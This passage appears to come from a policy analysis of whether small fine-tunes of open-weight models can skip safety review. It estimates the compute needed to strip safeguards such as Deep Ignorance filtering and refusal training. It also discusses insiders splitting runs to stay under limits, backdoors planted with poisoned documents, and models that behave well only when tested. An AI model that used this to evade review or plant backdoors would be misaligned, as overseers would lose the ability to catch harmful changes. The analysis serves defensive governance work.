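Several of these inputs are weak, starting with the $200, which is the price of an attack that failed. The later attack by Rosati and colleagues brought the same kind of model to 60% on WMDP with roughly a fortieth of the compute, or about $5 at the same rates. But reaching that score is easier than giving a novice real help with a weapon, which might cost much more than $200. The $200 figure could therefore be too high or too low.

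The figure for algorithms is also a poor fit. It describes how much less compute developers need to train a new model to a given level, whereas an attacker starts from fixed, published weights. New training methods help the attacker only if they also work for fine-tuning those weights. But attacks can improve faster than threefold a year. The fortyfold drop for Deep Ignorance came within about a year of the developers' report.

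A compute cost of $10,000 might stop a curious amateur, but it is unlikely to stop a group that can pay for a laboratory to build a biological weapon, because compute is only one of its many expenses. Lack of skill used to stop amateurs too, but it is becoming less of an obstacle now that AI agents can set up and run a fine-tune. The cost of data might be a better barrier, at least for attackers who can't copy the data the developer filtered out.

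Cheaper hardware makes no difference to a change threshold, because L(H) is measured in FLOP and an insider uses the company's machines anyway. But if better attack methods cut the compute needed for a successful attack to a third each year, a threshold set at 1/27 of what the best known attack needs today would have no margin left after three years.

### The ceiling set by training from scratch

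The ceiling that Sakamoto and colleagues described, which is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, is easy to estimate for Deep Ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 processor-hours for one full pretraining run, which comes to between $47,000 and $94,000 at the rates above. (All of the project's pretraining runs together came under a compute contract worth $476,000.)

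The $741,000 target is well above that ceiling. If prices fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, no safeguard could keep the cost of supplying this model's missing knowledge above $10,000 for three years, because by then training a new model would cost only about $600 to $1,300. If only hardware improves, the required $27,000 is below the ceiling, so a good enough safeguard is possible.

The cost of training a larger model would take longer to fall to a given level. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $100,000 after a little over three years at the faster rate, and less than $10,000 after almost five. At the slower rate, the cost would take nearly 14 years to fall below $100,000.

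The ceiling on attack compute is probably lower than the compute needed for full training. Most pretraining text is irrelevant to the harm an attacker intends, so an attacker could leave much of it out. Downloading a different model is also often easier. EleutherAI published the unfiltered version of Deep Ignorance for research, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has more knowledge of the relevant biology than that version does. Neither is a frontier model, so this matters little in practice, but the same could happen at the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An attacker who can't break one company's safeguards may only have to wait until another company publishes a comparable model without them. Three years of protection would therefore require most developers of open models to adopt safeguards of similar strength.

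### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Most durability tests used models with up to 8 billion weights, and the models people worry about are much larger. A simple way to extend the estimates is a power law:

> C = C₀ · (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the compute needed to successfully attack a model with N₀ weights, and C is the compute needed for a model with N weights. Attacking a model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much compute if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

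The table shows how large k has to be to keep the price above $10,000 for three years, for each of the two Deep Ignorance starting prices. N₀ is 7 billion throughout.

| Size of model | $200, falling 1.4 times a year | $200, falling 4.2 times a year | $5, falling 1.4 times a year | $5, falling 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 700 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
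| 2.8 trillion weights (as in Kimi K3) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Under the FLOP formula, k is 1 if an attacker needs the same amount of data for every size of model, below 1 if larger models need less, and above 1 if they need more. Many of the largest models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those weights, which further lowers k. Of the twelve combinations in the table, only the one for the largest model under the most favourable assumptions would be met with k at or below 1.

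The limited evidence suggests a value near 1 for refusals, since Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 examples to corrupt even the unprotected 70-billion-weight model. With a form of jailbreak-tuning, their Qwen3-32B model reached a harmfulness score of 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the 8-billion version. They describe these experiments as preliminary. Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents to create a backdoor, which fits the same pattern.

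For missing knowledge, no published test seems to have measured k. Casper and colleagues list a related open question, whether larger models that learn more from each example need more thorough filtering. Training a series of filtered models of different sizes and attacking each one would settle much of this but would take a lot of compute, since the one size O'Brien and colleagues studied needed a contract of nearly half a million dollars.

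Even k = 1 would not help a change threshold, because the employee's fine-tune also takes proportionally more compute on a larger model. A threshold set as a share of pretraining compute works less well as models grow. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so pretraining compute grows faster than the number of weights, while the number of fine-tuning examples stays at 64. On a model with 70 billion weights, the EU's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk would allow more than 400 million passes over those examples.

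### What an exemption would require

Suppose a developer still wants to let small fine-tunes skip review. The condition T < L(H) can't be checked directly, because L(H) is unknown. What the developer does know is the compute of the smallest successful attack so far, A(H), which is an upper limit on L(H). A workable rule would be:

> total fine-tuning compute since the last review ≤ A(H) / m

where m is a safety margin to allow for better attacks that nobody has found yet.

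A(H) is undefined until someone specifies the harm H and how to measure it, such as "biosecurity accuracy above 60% on WMDP, with general ability intact". The exemption covers only the part of the review that deals with this harm. A fine-tune could skip the biology tests and still need the tests for refusals, or for the kinds of misconduct that no durability test covers.

Estimates of A(H) have to come from independent testers who are trying to find the lowest value they can. Developers' own tests produced budgets that a model survived, but A(H) may be far below those budgets, so they can't stand in for it. If nobody has yet broken a safeguard, that is a reason to commission more attacks before exempting anything.

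Past attacks give some idea of how large a safety margin should be. Independent testers broke RepNoise with about a twenty-fifth of the compute it had survived in its developers' tests, and Deep Ignorance with about a fortieth. A margin of 100 would have covered both, but it is a judgement, because the next attack could need less than a hundredth of the compute the last one did.

Even with this moderate margin, the exemption would cover very little fine-tuning. For biology in the Deep Ignorance model, A(H) is at most 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the exemption would end at 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is about 82,000 tokens, or 160 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each. The employee's 3,000 conversations would take about 18 times the limit. To exempt that run, the developer would have to cut the margin from 100 to about 5, much less than independent testers have already found. For refusals in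 an ordinary model, A(H) is about 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the exemption would end at 10¹³ FLOP, roughly one training step on one short example.

An insider can split a large run into ten small ones, each starting from the result of the last, so the developer has to add up all the compute between the reviewed checkpoint and the current weights. The developer also needs a second total for separate attempts from the same checkpoint, which should include runs the insider discarded. A company that makes hundreds of fine-tunes a year would have to keep this second total for each employee or customer, since a single total for the whole company would reach the limit within days. Both totals require reliable proof of which checkpoint each run started from.

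**An expiry date.** If the smallest known attack shrinks by a factor of g each year, a margin of m lasts

> log m / log g years

A 100-fold margin lasts about four years if attacks improve threefold a year, but only 15 months if they improve fortyfold. Renewing the exemption annually, with new independent tests, would be cautious at the first rate and barely adequate at the second. The exemption should also lapse when someone publishes an attack that takes less compute than A(H), and stay lapsed until the developer has recalculated the limit.

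### Using size to add review instead

The developer can also use T as a trigger, giving every change above T a full review and putting changes below T through whatever other checks it has. This works even if T isn't below L(H), as long as large changes are more likely than small ones to bring new abilities. That is plausible, and nothing in the durability tests contradicts it. If the trigger misses a harmful small change, the other checks can still catch it, whereas an exemption removes those checks.

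Compute thresholds are useful because they are easy to apply. The Commission's spokesperson called the EU's compute criterion for general-purpose models fairly straightforward and easy for companies to assess. An auditor can check a training log against the electricity and processor time used, without access to the training data or expertise in biological weapons. Capability tests are harder to standardise because scores change with the wording of the questions and the testers' effort, and a company under pressure to release a model can dispute what the results mean. Once everyone has agreed how to count, it is hard to dispute whether a run used 10²⁰ FLOP.

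Quick automated tests take little compute, which weakens the usual objection that checking small changes is too expensive. Answering a question takes only about two operations per weight per token, because there is no backward pass. Suppose the developer tests each new version on the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study and all 1,273 WMDP biosecurity questions, allowing 500 tokens for each. For the Deep Ignorance model, this takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute for the employee's fine-tune. Grading the answers adds to this, but a program can do it. The expensive part of a review is the time of specialists who attack the model by hand, and the developer can reserve that for changes above T and for small changes that do badly in the quick tests.

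Quick tests would miss a backdoor or a model that behaves well only during testing, so a developer could also pick some of the small changes at random for a full review. If 300 randomly chosen changes turn up no problems, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of small changes have a problem the review can detect. That figure is useful for honest mistakes but much less so for an insider, who needs to get only one bad change through, and that change could easily be left out of the sample.
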